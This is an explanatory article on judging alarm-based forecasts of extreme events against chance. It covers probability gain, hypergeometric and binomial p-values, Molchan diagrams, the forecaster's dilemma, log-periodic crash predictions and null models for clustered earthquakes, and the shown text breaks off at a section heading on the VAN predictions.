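# Testing whether a forecasting rule found by a large search beats chance

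## Rules, alarms, hits and false alarms

A forecasting rule for extreme events uses current measurements to warn that a flood, a market crash or an earthquake will follow. Researchers use such rules when the system behind the events is too complex to model in full. The rules rely on precursors, which Hallerberg and Kantz (2008), in *When are Extreme Events the better predictable, the larger they are?*, define as patterns in the data that typically come before an event. Some events occur without the precursor, and it sometimes appears when no event follows. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, list animal behaviour, the water level in wells, radio waves and cloud formations among the precursors that people have tried for earthquakes. They add that almost any method will succeed now and then, whether or not it has merit. A list of successes therefore means little without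 an estimate of how many would have occurred by chance. The problem gets worse when someone uses a computer to try hundreds or thousands of rules and reports the best one.

An invented river town has 40 years of records, with floods in 8 of those years. An analyst who wants a warning some months ahead tries 200 rules, built from ten predictors (autumn rainfall, snow depth, distant sea temperatures and so on), each with five thresholds and four time windows. The best flood rule predicts a flood in the following calendar year if rainfall in the hills from October to December exceeds 400 millimetres. It raises 10 alarms, and the town floods in 6 of the 10 alarm years. The analyst wants to know whether the rule will help predict the next flood or whether the search has turned up a coincidence.

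### Counting the alarms

The flood rule is one candidate rule, an exact recipe for raising alarms that specifies a predictor, a threshold, a time window and sometimes a region. Changing the threshold to 380 millimetres gives a different candidate rule, even if it raises nearly the same alarms. The target event is the extreme event that the rule is meant to forecast. It is also defined by a fixed threshold, and here it is a year in which the river rises above five metres at the town gauge. An alarm is a stretch of time, or of time and space, in which the rule forecasts a target event. An alarm followed by a target event is a hit, an alarm followed by none is a false alarm, and a target event without an alarm is a miss.

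| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 6 hits | 4 false alarms | 10 |
| No alarm | 2 misses | 28 quiet years | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Counting hits and false alarms is easy when each alarm covers one whole year, because a year either has a flood or does not. Counting is harder for earthquake forecasts, because one alarm may contain two earthquakes and two overlapping alarms may contain the same one. Luen and Stark therefore count successful alarms and predicted earthquakes separately.

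The threshold for the target event needs to be fixed before anyone looks at the alarms. Otherwise the analyst could raise it from 5 metres to 5.2 and perhaps turn the two misses into ordinary wet years. Even a threshold fixed in advance leaves the analyst some choice, because instruments and data sets differ on when it was crossed. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted record-breaking heat over land in 2022 in two standard reconstructions of the weather. One contained 622,799 cases and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

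Two shares summarise the table. The prediction rate is the share of target events that fell within alarms: 6 of 8, or 75%. The alarm fraction is the share of the time under alarm: 10 of 40 years, or 25%. Someone who picked 10 alarm years blindly would expect to cover a quarter of the floods, which is 2. Dividing the prediction rate by the alarm fraction gives the probability gain:

probability gain = (6/8) ÷ (10/40) = 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3

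A gain of 1 means the rule does no better than guessing. The flood rule's gain of 3 means it has three times the hits expected from random guessing with the same number of alarms. The gain also equals (6/10) ÷ (8/40). Floods came in 60% of the alarm years and 20% of all years, so they were three times as frequent in alarm years as in the record as a whole.

*ANADEF* (2026), a paper on earthquake alarms, warns that the gain can grow enormously when the alarm fraction is close to zero and the sample is small. Suppose another of the analyst's rules raises a single alarm in 40 years and a flood follows. Its prediction rate is 1 in 8, its alarm fraction is 1 in 40, and its gain is 5, the highest any rule can reach on this record. It beats the flood rule's gain because of one year. The probability difference, which is the prediction rate minus the alarm fraction, is steadier. It is 0.50 for the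 flood rule and 0.10 for the rule with one alarm.

Papers define "false alarm rate" differently, which matters when comparing published rules. Luen and Stark divide false alarms by all alarms, which gives 4 in 10, or 40%, for the flood rule. Hallerberg and Kantz divide them by all the occasions on which no event occurred, which gives 4 in 32, or 12.5%. Weather forecasters often call the first measure the false alarm ratio, as *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) does.

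### Why hits alone prove nothing

A rule can get more hits simply by raising more alarms. If the analyst lowers the rainfall threshold from 400 millimetres to 300, the rule raises more alarms and cannot lose any hits. At a threshold of zero, every year is an alarm year, all 8 floods are hits, and the prediction rate is 100%. The alarm fraction is also 100%, so the gain is 1. Luen and Stark make the same point about an alarm that covers the whole study region for the whole period, which always succeeds but carries no information. At the other extreme, a rule that never raises an alarm has no false alarms.

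Hallerberg and Kantz use a rule that raises an alarm when recent measurements fall within a certain distance of the precursor pattern. They widen that distance step by step from zero until the alarm is always on. At each step, they plot the share of events predicted against the share of occasions without an event that were wrongly under alarm. Guessing follows the diagonal, so a useful rule has to lie above it. Earthquake researchers often use a similar plot, the Molchan diagram, which shows the share of events missed against the alarm fraction. On that diagram, the flood rule misses 25% of floods at an alarm fraction of 25%, where guessing would miss 75%.

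*A way to synchronize models with seismic faults for earthquake forecasting* reduces the comparison to one number by adding the share of time under alarm to the share of events missed. A guesser scores 1 on average, however many alarms they raise, and a perfect forecast scores close to 0 when events are rare. The flood rule scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The sum fixes how much a year under alarm counts relative to a missed flood, and a town may well weigh them differently. Luen and Stark avoid choosing a weighting by tuning competing rules until their alarm fractions are equal and then comparing their prediction rates.

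Specialists know this, but false alarms remain a problem in their work. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) describes methods that raise alarms before certain large earthquakes but also in many periods when no earthquake follows.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Most people would notice a permanent alarm. The same fault can go unnoticed in forecasts that look reasonable, and it appears when people judge forecasters only by the disasters that happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and showed it with a simulation.

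They drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each outcome was the sum of a part a good forecaster could know beforehand, with a third of the variance, and a part nobody could know. The perfect forecaster always forecast the predictable part. A second forecaster knew nothing and always forecast the average, 0. The third, whom they called the extremist, added 2.5 to each of the perfect forecaster's forecasts. They measured the average size of each forecaster's error, first over all outcomes and then over those above 1.64, roughly the largest 5%.

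| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extremes. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.1. On average, only a third of that, about 0.7, was predictable, so the perfect forecaster falls about 1.4 short in these cases. The extremist forecasts about 3.2 and overshoots by only about 1.1. Selecting the largest outcomes favors cases where unpredictable luck pushed the outcome up, so a forecaster who always exaggerates scores well on them without having predicted that luck.

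Exaggerating no longer helps when the predictable part is large. In the same simulation with a stronger signal, the perfect forecaster also does best on the extremes. The dilemma arises in fields where prediction is weak, and Lerch and colleagues give economics and seismology as likely examples. They also found it in real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model with parameters and uncertainty that changed over time beat a simpler one in all eight comparisons over the full period. When they used only the tenth or so of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation, the simpler model won all eight. Judged on those inflation quarters alone, all four models even seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which makes no sense.

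Public judgement of forecasters works much like the restricted score. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press focused on economists who had predicted it. But Denrell and Fang (2010), as summarised by Lerch and colleagues, found that forecasters in the Wall Street Journal's economic survey who did better on extreme cases tended to do worse overall.

The dilemma became part of a dispute over whether AI weather models can forecast records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected about 249,000 cases from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind over land broke a local record for the month. On those cases the European weather centre's physics-based model had smaller errors than three leading AI models at nearly all lead times. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI-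 and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, objected to the choice of cases. A score restricted to cases in which a record fell includes every miss but no false alarms. AI models of this kind seldom forecast a record because they learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. In a parallel study, Biegert and colleagues found that the AI models' errors on extremes were mainly misses, while the physics model's were mainly false alarms.

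Zhang and colleagues knew of this danger and ran further checks, including one that selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. The physics model still scored better, so the dilemma cannot explain the whole gap. Much of the rest depends on whether the forecasts are scored as issued or for the information left in them after their biases are corrected. When Biegert and colleagues scored the corrected forecasts on all cases, one of the AI models, GraphCast, beat the physics model for every variable and lead time. Wessel and colleagues then compared newer AI models that issue probabilities with the European centre's physics-based probability forecasts. They set the heat thresholds from 1979–2017 data and scored every case in 2022. The best AI model improved on the physics-based forecasts of record heat three days ahead by 24%, but the ranking depended on which data they used as the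 truth. Against ERA5, one of the two standard reconstructions of the weather, the physics-based forecasts of record heat three days ahead scored better than the AI models'. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again scored better, the best of them by 10%.

According to Lerch and colleagues, the only remedy is to score all the available cases. For an alarm rule, that means using all four cells of the table, including the years with neither an alarm nor a flood. It is safe to group the years by what the rule forecast and compare how often floods followed an alarm (6 in 10) with how often they followed no alarm (2 in 30). Looking only at the 8 flood years gives the 75% hit rate, and on that number alone a permanent alarm scores best. A fair score also has to state the alarm fraction, keep the target event's threshold unchanged, and compare the result with that of a guesser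 who issues as many alarms.

### Three questions about the flood rule

To say that a rule did better than the guesser, a researcher needs an exact statement of what "only chance" means, called the null hypothesis. The simplest null hypothesis for the flood rule is that its alarms are unrelated to the floods, as if someone had drawn the 10 alarm years from a hat. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as good as the one observed, which here means 6 hits or more. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting the null hypothesis also does not prove that the rule works. Luen and Stark call that inference erroneous, because the null hypothesis may fail for some other reason, such as a poor model of how earthquakes occur.

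Asking whether the flood rule is real therefore means asking three things, and a yes to one of them does not settle the others.

- Does the rule beat guessing? It has 6 hits where a guesser with 10 alarms would average 2. The p-value measures how surprising that is, provided that drawing years from a hat is a fair model of guessing. If floods come in runs of wet years, it may not be.
- Does it beat guessing after a search? The analyst kept the best of 200 rules. The best of 200 worthless rules would also score well above 2 hits, so the fair opponent is a guesser who gets 200 tries.
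- Does it hold on new events? The analyst chose the 400-millimetre threshold because it fitted these 8 floods, so the same floods cannot also serve as an independent test. That takes floods that played no part in the choice, and at 8 floods in 40 years a decade of waiting brings about two.

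## The probability that guessing scores as many hits

If the analyst fixed the flood rule before looking at any of the 40 years, it is easy to calculate the probability that a guesser with 10 alarms would match the rule's 6 hits by luck. The corrections for searching through 200 rules start from this probability.

### Drawing the alarm years from a hat

Put 40 slips of paper in a hat, one for each year, and draw 10. There are 847,660,528 different sets of 10 years, and a guesser is equally likely to draw any of them. A set with exactly 6 hits contains 6 of the 8 flood years, which allows 28 choices, and 4 of the 32 years without a flood, which allows 35,960. Every choice of flood years can go with every choice of quiet years, so 28 × 35,960 = 1,006,880 sets have exactly 6 hits. Another 39,680 sets have 7 hits, and 496 have all 8. Adding them up gives the p-value:

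1,047,056 ÷ 847,660,528 = 0.0012

A guesser would do as well as the flood rule about once in 810 tries. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric calculation. For a record of N periods, of which n contain a target event and r are under alarm, the probability of exactly k hits is

C(n, k) × C(N − n, r − k) ÷ C(N, r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The p-value is the sum of this expression from the observed number of hits up to the largest possible number.

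Holding the alarm years fixed and scattering the 8 floods over the 40 years at random gives the same probability. Luen and Stark describe null hypotheses of this kind for earthquakes, in which the predictions stay fixed and the earthquakes are random. The two methods agree here only because the shuffling treats all years alike, and they can give different answers when events cluster.

Adding the probabilities of 7 and 8 hits hardly changes the result here, since exactly 6 hits already has probability 0.0012. It matters in longer records, where every exact count is improbable. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times gives exactly 500 heads with probability only 0.025, even though that is the most likely count. The probability of 500 heads or more is 0.51, which is a sensible measure of how surprising the result is. The probability of at least the observed count, called the tail, is also an error rate.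 If the analyst accepted every rule that scored 6 hits or more with 10 alarms, a worthless rule would pass 0.12% of the time.

### Giving each flood its own chance

The binomial calculation treats each flood, rather than each alarm year, as a trial. If a quarter of the record is under alarm, each flood has a 25% chance of falling within an alarm. The probability that the guesser catches six particular floods and misses the other two is 0.25⁶ × 0.75², or 0.00014. There are 28 ways to pick the six, so the probability of exactly six hits is 0.0038. Adding the probabilities of seven and eight hits gives 0.0042 for six or more.

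| Hits | Probability of this many or more, hypergeometric | The same, binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.089 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| 6 | 0.0012 | 0.0042 |

The hypergeometric figure is the right one for the flood rule. Each year can count as a flood year only once, so after the guesser has caught one flood, only 9 alarm years remain among the other 39, and the chance of catching the next flood falls from 25% to 23%. The binomial calculation ignores this. It suits events such as earthquakes, several of which can occur during one alarm. It also handles alarms of unequal length, because it needs only the share of time they cover. When the periods far outnumber the events, the two calculations nearly agree. Both assume that one event does not change the odds of the next.

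### Judging every threshold at once

Both calculations judge the rule at one threshold, 400 millimetres. The Molchan diagram, which plots misses against alarm fraction, can show all the thresholds. When the threshold is so high that no year qualifies, the alarm fraction is 0 and the rule misses every flood. Lowering the threshold adds an alarm for the wettest autumn, then the second wettest, and so on. Each new alarm moves the point 1/40 to the right, and if a flood follows, the point also drops by 1/8. The path ends with every year under alarm and no flood missed. A guesser's path fluctuates around the diagonal between these two corners, and a useful rule's path runs below it.

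In *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, Zechar and Jordan (2008) reduced the path to a single number, the area skill score, which is the area of the diagram above the path. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a random one scores 1/2 on average. For the flood rule, suppose that the 8 floods followed the autumns ranked 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 16 and 28 by rainfall. Six of these are in the top ten, which gives the 6 hits. The score is the average, over the floods, of the share of years not yet under alarm when the falling threshold reaches that flood. The ranks average 9, so on average 22.5% of the 40 years are under alarm by then, and the score is 0.775. Because alarms cover whole years, a random ranking of these years averages 0.49 rather than 1/2, and a perfect ranking reaches only 0.89, since it still needs 8 alarm years to catch 8 floods. *ANADEF* uses a rescaled version in which guessing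 scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

The area score removes the temptation to report only the best threshold, but the predictor and time window must still be chosen. However, it gives some credit for the flood at rank 28, which the rule catches only by raising alarms in 70% of years, too often for any town to act on it. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, points out that the score is unstable when there are few target events. With 8 floods, the scores of worthless rankings have a standard deviation of 0.09, so scores of 0.6 are common.

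Zechar and Jordan use the binomial tail for a single alarm. *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) describes using the same formula to draw a line across the diagram, which marks the number of hits at each alarm fraction where the tail drops to 5% or less. For 8 floods and an alarm fraction of 25%, that takes 5 hits. The line is valid only for one threshold chosen beforehand, because a path has up to 40 chances to cross it.

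When alarms cover space as well as time, the alarm fraction on the horizontal axis must account for where earthquakes usually occur. If half of a region's area has 90% of its earthquakes, a permanent alarm over that half covers 50% of the map and catches 90% of the events, a gain of 1.8 without any ability to predict when earthquakes will occur. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which weights each place by its rate of past earthquakes. The permanent alarm then has an alarm fraction of 90% and a gain of 1. Molchan proved that the results of guessing all fall on the diagonal only under this weighting. *Earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010) shows how to include the uncertainty in these estimated rates when calculating the significance of a prediction record.

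The weighting can change whether a method appears to beat guessing. In a ten-year experiment in forecasting Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, Zechar and Jordan used a smoothed record of where past earthquakes had occurred as the reference. Neither a pattern-recognition method nor the national seismic hazard map did significantly better than this simple reference.

### The crash roulette

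In 2001 Sornette and Johansen, in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, applied the hypergeometric calculation to stock market crashes. They called it the crash "roulette". Their rule rested on a pattern that two groups of physicists had independently proposed in 1996. Before a crash, the theory goes, traders imitate one another, prices rise faster and faster, and the price swings around this rise speed up as a critical date approaches. The formula for the price at time t is

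A + B(t_c − t)^β + C(t_c − t)^β cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

where t_c is the critical date, at which the bubble ends, often in a crash. The exponent β sets how sharply the price accelerates, and ω sets the rhythm of the swings. Researchers call the pattern log-periodic because the swings are regular in the logarithm of the time left. *Critical Market Crashes* gives the ratio between one gap from peak to peak and the next as e^(2π/ω). For ω between 6 and 9, each gap is between 2 and 2.9 times as long as the one after it. Fitting the curve means choosing seven numbers.

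Sornette and Johansen fitted it to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from about 1980 to 1999, using a window of about a year and a half that they moved forward one trading week at a time. They counted a fit as an alarm if β was between 0.1 and 0.8, ω was between 6 and 9, B was negative, and small shifts in the dates gave similar results. They searched for critical dates from one week to about 0.2 years after the last data point, and found nine alarms.

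| Year of alarm | What followed | Classed as |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Fall of about 30% | Hit |
| 1984 | Fall of about 30% | Hit |
| 1985 | No large fall | False alarm |
| 1987 | Fall of about 50% | Hit |
| 1989 | Fall of about 35% | Hit |
| 1991 | Fall of about 7% in one day | False alarm |
| 1992 | Fall of about 15% | Marginal |
| 1993 | Fall of about 20% | Marginal |
| 1997 | Fall of about 35% | Hit |

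For this calculation, Sornette and Johansen counted both marginal cases as false alarms, which left 5 hits and 4 false alarms. They also recorded one miss, a fall of about 25% in the summer of 1990. They divided the 20 years into 120 two-month periods, 6 of which contained a crash. There are 6 × 6,672,876, or about 40 million, ways to choose 5 of the 6 crash periods and 4 of the other 114, and about 10.5 trillion ways to place 9 alarms in 120 periods. The ratio, 3.8 in a million, is the probability that 9 alarms placed at random score exactly 5 hits. Including the chance of 6 hits raises it only to 3.9 in a million. Sornette and Johansen also considered that they might have overlooked some crashes. One more missed crash would raise the probability to 1.3 in 100,000, and five more would raise it to 2.5 in 10,000.

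Only 6 of the 120 periods contained a crash, so an alarm placed at random has a 5% chance of being right, and nine of them average 0.45 hits. Sornette and Johansen's rule scored 5 hits with 9 alarms, a probability gain of 11. They rightly reject the comparison with coin tossing, because an alarm raised by a coin toss would be right half the time only if half the periods contained a crash. Someone who tossed a coin for every period would raise about 60 alarms, catch about 3 of the 6 crashes and be wrong about 57 times.

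### How the nine alarms came about

The arithmetic is correct, but one problem with the inputs is the use of two-month boxes. The alarms lasted between 0.05 and 0.21 years, and the fits looked up to 0.2 years beyond the last data point. If each alarm runs from its first day to 0.2 years after its last, the nine together cover about 2.9 of the 20 years, an alarm fraction of 14% instead of 7.5%. The binomial probability of predicting at least 5 of the 6 crashes by chance is then 3 in 10,000, roughly 85 times the published figure but still small. Sornette and Johansen said that their estimates hold up under large changes in the time window, and this result partly supports that claim.

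They also decided which falls were crashes after seeing the alarms. They cautiously treated the two marginal cases as false alarms. Counting both as hits would have lowered the probability to about 5 in a billion. They left out other large falls because, they wrote, most belonged to the turbulent periods after crashes they had already identified. As a check, the hits can be recounted with the later definition in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2010), which requires a fall of 25% within 60 weekdays of a peak that was the highest point in 262 weekdays. In the same two decades, six crashes meet this definition, beginning in 1980, 1981, 1987, 1989, 1994 and 1997. The 1984 alarm becomes a false alarm, and the 1993 alarm may or may not count as a hit, because it ended about six weeks before the peak of January 1994. That leaves 4 or 5 hits,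 and the probability that guessing scores as many is at most 2 in 10,000.

Chance is a poor explanation here however the doubtful cases are classified, though in other records their classification decides whether chance can explain the hits. *Risk and return* examines earthquake forecasts from a method called Reverse Tracing of Precursors, whose developers had not rigorously specified their first two "successes" in advance. With those two alarms included, the method shows significant skill. Under a stricter reading, its skill falls slightly short of significance.

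A more serious problem is that the researchers had already used some of the crashes to develop the pattern. Before this test, the group had published fits for the Hong Kong crashes of 1987, 1994 and 1997. To support the range for ω, Sornette and Johansen also showed its values for eight Hong Kong bubbles, including those that ended in 1987, 1989 and 1997. Three of the five hits were therefore on crashes that the researchers already knew fit the pattern. Without those three crashes and their alarms, 2 hits remain from 6 alarms, on 3 crashes in 117 periods. Guessing would score at least that many hits with probability 0.0065, or about 1 in 150. That would still be significant for a single rule fixed in advance, but a search through a few hundred worthless rules would probably find one that did as well.

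Some of the evidence did not depend on hindsight. Sornette and Johansen say they did not know of the 1981 crash until their procedure flagged it. In September 1997 they also registered with a French office a forecast of market turmoil for the end of October, and they report a 400% profit from trading on it. But they declined to publish their full method, writing that they were "obviously not going to divulge our technique", so a reader cannot tell how many versions of the procedure came before the final one. In a rejoinder, *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum, an economist who had helped propose the pattern in 1996, objected that nobody could then test or reproduce the results. The objection matters here because the roulette probability holds only for a rule that stayed fixed.

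### Later tests and the replies

Feigenbaum's own test, in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, covered a single crash. He analysed daily changes in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, before October 1987. The log-periodic part was statistically significant when he used all the data, but not when he left out the final year. Sornette and Johansen answered that this removes the stretch closest to the critical date, where the signal is strongest, and that their own forecasts had used data to within a few months of it. The reply is fair on its own terms, but it also means that the pattern offers a few months' warning at most and that a test on earlier data cannot count against it.

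Their best evidence against chance came from fitting the curve to series not chosen because a crash followed. Only two qualified out of 1,000 artificial price series from a standard model in which calm and turbulent spells alternate. Six qualified out of 50 randomly chosen 400-week stretches of the Dow Jones index, and all six preceded the crashes of 1929, 1962 or 1987. Feigenbaum replied that the simulations rule out only one model of how prices behave without the pattern.

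The pattern did less well on a longer record. In *Predicting critical crashes?*, v. Bothmer and Meister fitted the curve to the Dow Jones from 1912 to 2000, using windows of 750 trading days moved forward five days at a time. Four falls in that period exceeded 15%. An alarm on a random date would have preceded one of them by a year or less 4.8% of the time. Alarms that relied on a close fit succeeded 3.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Alarms that required ω to lie between 7 and 13 succeeded 8.9% of the time, slightly under twice the rate for random dates.

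The success rate rose to 54% when they added a condition from the theory, that the implied risk of a crash must never be negative. They took this as strong evidence for the model, but they had chosen the range for ω after plotting its values before these same crashes. The 65 successful alarms also amount to far fewer than 65 independent pieces of evidence, because successive windows share 745 of their 750 days and the authors say that only the crashes of 1929 and 1987 were directly predicted. A binomial calculation that treated the alarms as independent would give a tiny, meaningless probability.

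Brée and Joseph fitted the curve to the period before each of the 11 Hong Kong crashes that their definition found between 1970 and 2008. The best fits had β and ω within the published ranges for 7 of them. Two of the 11, in 2000 and 2007, came after the period of the earlier studies, and only the fit for 2007 qualified. They also found that the earlier studies had moved the start of the bubble forward for four of eight crashes, by two months to three years, and each choice of start date gives the curve another chance to fit. But Brée and Joseph fitted only the periods before crashes, so 7 in 11 is a prediction rate without an alarm fraction, and a curve that qualified in every period would have scored 11 in 11.

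Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, replied that good practice had changed, and that researchers should now fit from many starting dates and search more widely before settling on a curve. They tested this approach on artificial series that contained the pattern and heavy noise and ended 60 days before the critical date. The estimates missed the true date by 4 days on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 days. The experiment shows that the method can find a pattern that exists, but measuring how often it raises a false alarm requires testing it on data without the pattern.

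They also argued that the model covers only crashes that grow out of a bubble. Of 49 extreme falls, they attributed 25 to bubbles, 22 to outside events and 2 to a slow decline in Japan. The distinction is reasonable, but it can bias a count of hits and misses. If researchers decide after a fall whether it was the predictable kind, they can reclassify a miss as an outside event and drop it from the count, which raises the prediction rate without improving the rule.

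The limits on the curve have also changed. In 2001 Sornette and Johansen dismissed one of Feigenbaum's fits because its β exceeded 1. Sornette later stopped requiring that limit, and *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* is partly a reply to Johansen, who criticised the change. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* describes two forecasts made in advance, one that came true and one that failed.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) still uses the pattern as one of several diagnostics for a possible bubble in AI investment, though it notes that the pattern has long been difficult to fit. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tested it on simulated networks, some with the pattern built in and some without. When the pattern was built in, the fitted curve forecast the collapse early and accurately. But the curve also fitted closely when networks without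 the pattern collapsed, so the common standard of accepting a fit that accounts for more than 85% of the variation gave false confidence. The paper recommends checking whether the data contain distinct cycles of the pattern before trusting the forecast.

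## Choosing what counts as chance when events cluster

Drawing alarm years from a hat gives every year the same chance of being picked. Real floods may come in runs, because wet ground and full reservoirs carry over from one year to the next. Suppose the river town's 8 floods came in years 4 to 6, 17 and 18, and 29 to 31 of the record, and the flood rule raised its alarms in years 5 to 7, 18 and 19, and 29 to 33. The rule still has 6 hits, 4 false alarms and 2 misses, so its p-value is still 0.0012.

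A second rule could ignore rainfall and predict a flood in the year after every flood. On this record it raises 8 alarms and scores 5 hits. Someone who picks 8 years at random would do at least as well with probability 0.0038, so this rule passes the test too. Both p-values are correct, and both are evidence that the alarms and the floods are related. But the second rule succeeds only because floods tend to come in consecutive years, and the first may succeed for the same reason. Testing whether rainfall adds anything requires a model of chance that allows for these runs.

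### Five models of chance

Luen and Stark list the models of chance that earthquake researchers have used. The first four rows below cover most of them, and the fifth is the alternative Luen and Stark recommend.

| Model of chance | What varies at random | What a worthless rule can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | The events, equally likely at any place and time | Busy places, busy seasons, clusters |
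| Local historical rates | The events, likelier where they have been frequent | Busy seasons, clusters |
| Shuffled dates | The dates of the real events, dealt out among them again | Clusters |
| Random alarms | The alarms | Clusters, and busy places unless the guesser knows them |
| Simple rival rule | Nothing, or a coin that thins out the rival's alarms | Only what the rival leaves out |

A model that spreads events evenly over space and time is the easiest to beat. In 1987 Wyss and Burford reported that they had forecast a magnitude 4.6 earthquake near Stone Canyon, California, about a year ahead, based on a drop in the number of small earthquakes there. They estimated that the probability of succeeding by chance was below 5%. Luen and Stark point out that this estimate depends on the assumption that earthquakes strike evenly across the study area and through time.

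Basing the chance model on local historical rates removes the credit a rule would get just for predicting earthquakes where they are common, as weighting the alarm fraction does on the Molchan diagram. Kossobokov (2005), in *Testing earthquake prediction methods*, calls this model a "seismic roulette", with one sector on the wheel for each earthquake in a past catalogue. Each spin is independent of the last, but real earthquakes trigger others.

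Shuffling the dates keeps every location and magnitude and assumes that any earthquake could equally well have had any other's date. Under that assumption, two earthquakes that struck the same valley three days apart could just as easily have struck three years apart. *Micro-scale, mid-scale, and macro-scale in global seismicity identified by empirical mode decomposition* describes shuffling the magnitudes instead, which preserves the clustering of dates and tests whether a method can distinguish upcoming large earthquakes from small ones.

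A test can keep the earthquakes as they occurred and randomise only the alarms. Shi, Liu and Zhang, whose work Luen and Stark summarise, did this to judge China's official earthquake predictions for 1990–1998. They divided the country into 3,743 cells and compared the predictions with three methods of placing alarms at random. The first selected cells completely at random. The second selected each cell separately, with a probability weighted by its past earthquakes. The third used the same weights but always selected as many cells as the officials had. None of these methods could take account of an earthquake that had just happened.

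The chance baseline can be a simple rival rule that accounts for clustering. Common choices are persistence, which predicts that tomorrow will resemble today, and the seasonal average. If a second town has had 7 of its 8 floods in March or April, an alarm kept on throughout those two months has a prediction rate of 88% and an alarm fraction of 17%. That is a probability gain of more than 5 from a rule that uses only the date. El Niño forecasters face the same choice of baseline and have used two different null hypotheses.

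### A naive rule that beats chance

Luen and Stark used an obvious rule to show how much the choice of what counts as chance matters. After each of the 2,013 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more in a worldwide catalogue for 2000–2004, the rule predicted another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. To avoid counting ordinary aftershocks as successes, they gave no credit for an earthquake that followed a larger one within the same time and distance. The rule had 85 successes, with alarms covering less than 0.04% of the study area and period.

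They then held those alarms fixed and shuffled the earthquake dates 1,000 times. The best shuffle gave 48 successes, so the p-value was below 0.001. The result was weaker in a smaller sample, the 207 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in 2004. The rule had 7 successes there, some shuffles had up to 10, and the p-value was 0.041.

The rule relies only on the fact that earthquakes sometimes set off larger ones. It predicted only about 4% of the earthquakes, but it easily did better on the real catalogue than on the shuffled ones because shuffling separates the earthquakes in each cluster. In a shuffled catalogue, a foreshock and its main shock may be years apart, and the rule succeeds only when neighbouring earthquakes happen to fall close together in time.

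Luen and Stark's main objection is to holding the predictions fixed while the earthquakes vary. Forecasters usually base their predictions on recent earthquakes, so if the earthquakes had been different, the predictions would have been too. The objection is sound, but reissuing the alarms would not have been enough to fix this test. If the naive rule were rerun on each shuffled catalogue, it would raise alarms after the shuffled earthquakes, but two nearby earthquakes with random dates would still fall within 21 days of each other about as rarely as before. Simulating clustered earthquakes but keeping the old alarms would not help either, because the simulated clusters would fall on other dates. A fair test of this kind needs both clustered earthquakes and alarms reissued for each simulation.

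Testing a forecaster on simulated earthquakes is often impossible. Someone who predicts earthquakes from electric currents in the ground, for example, cannot measure the currents that would have preceded a simulated one. Luen and Stark add that large earthquakes are too rare for anyone to tell which statistical model of them is right. They therefore recommend keeping the real earthquakes and comparing the forecaster with an automatic alarm that goes off after every earthquake above a set size. If it goes off too often for a fair comparison, they keep each alarm with a fixed probability. They liken the automatic alarm to predicting rain tomorrow whenever it rains today, a rule that a meteorologist must beat to be of much use.

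### What a tie with a simple rule leaves open

On the clustered flood record, the rainfall rule has a probability gain of 3.0, about the same as the 3.1 for the rule that predicts a flood after every flood. The rainfall rule raises all 8 of the other rule's alarms and adds two, in years 29 and 33, the first of which is a hit.

Those two extra alarms are the only evidence that rainfall helps. Of the 32 years that did not follow a flood, 3 had floods. Placing 2 alarms at random among those 32 years would score at least one hit with probability 0.18, so the rule's one hit is weak evidence. Two hits would have been strong evidence, since random placement would achieve that with probability 0.006.

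The rainfall rule may still be useful despite the tie. Year 29 began a new run of floods, and a rule that waits for a flood can never warn of the first one in a run. A town might value that warning above all the others. Even a good forecaster may tie with a simple rule because little more can be known. *Earthquake prediction*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, compared automatic alarms with a standard model of how earthquakes trigger one another (ETAS). The model has five parameters and the automatic alarm has one, yet the model predicted Californian earthquakes only slightly better. The thesis finds that the model does not predict much better than the alarms even when earthquakes really follow it.

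The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to pay for the extra measurements, because a tie with the simple rule means they have not yet justified their cost. But the result depends on how the simple rule was tuned. If the analyst tries many windows for it and keeps the best, its score is as inflated as that of any other rule found by searching.

### The VAN predictions in Greece

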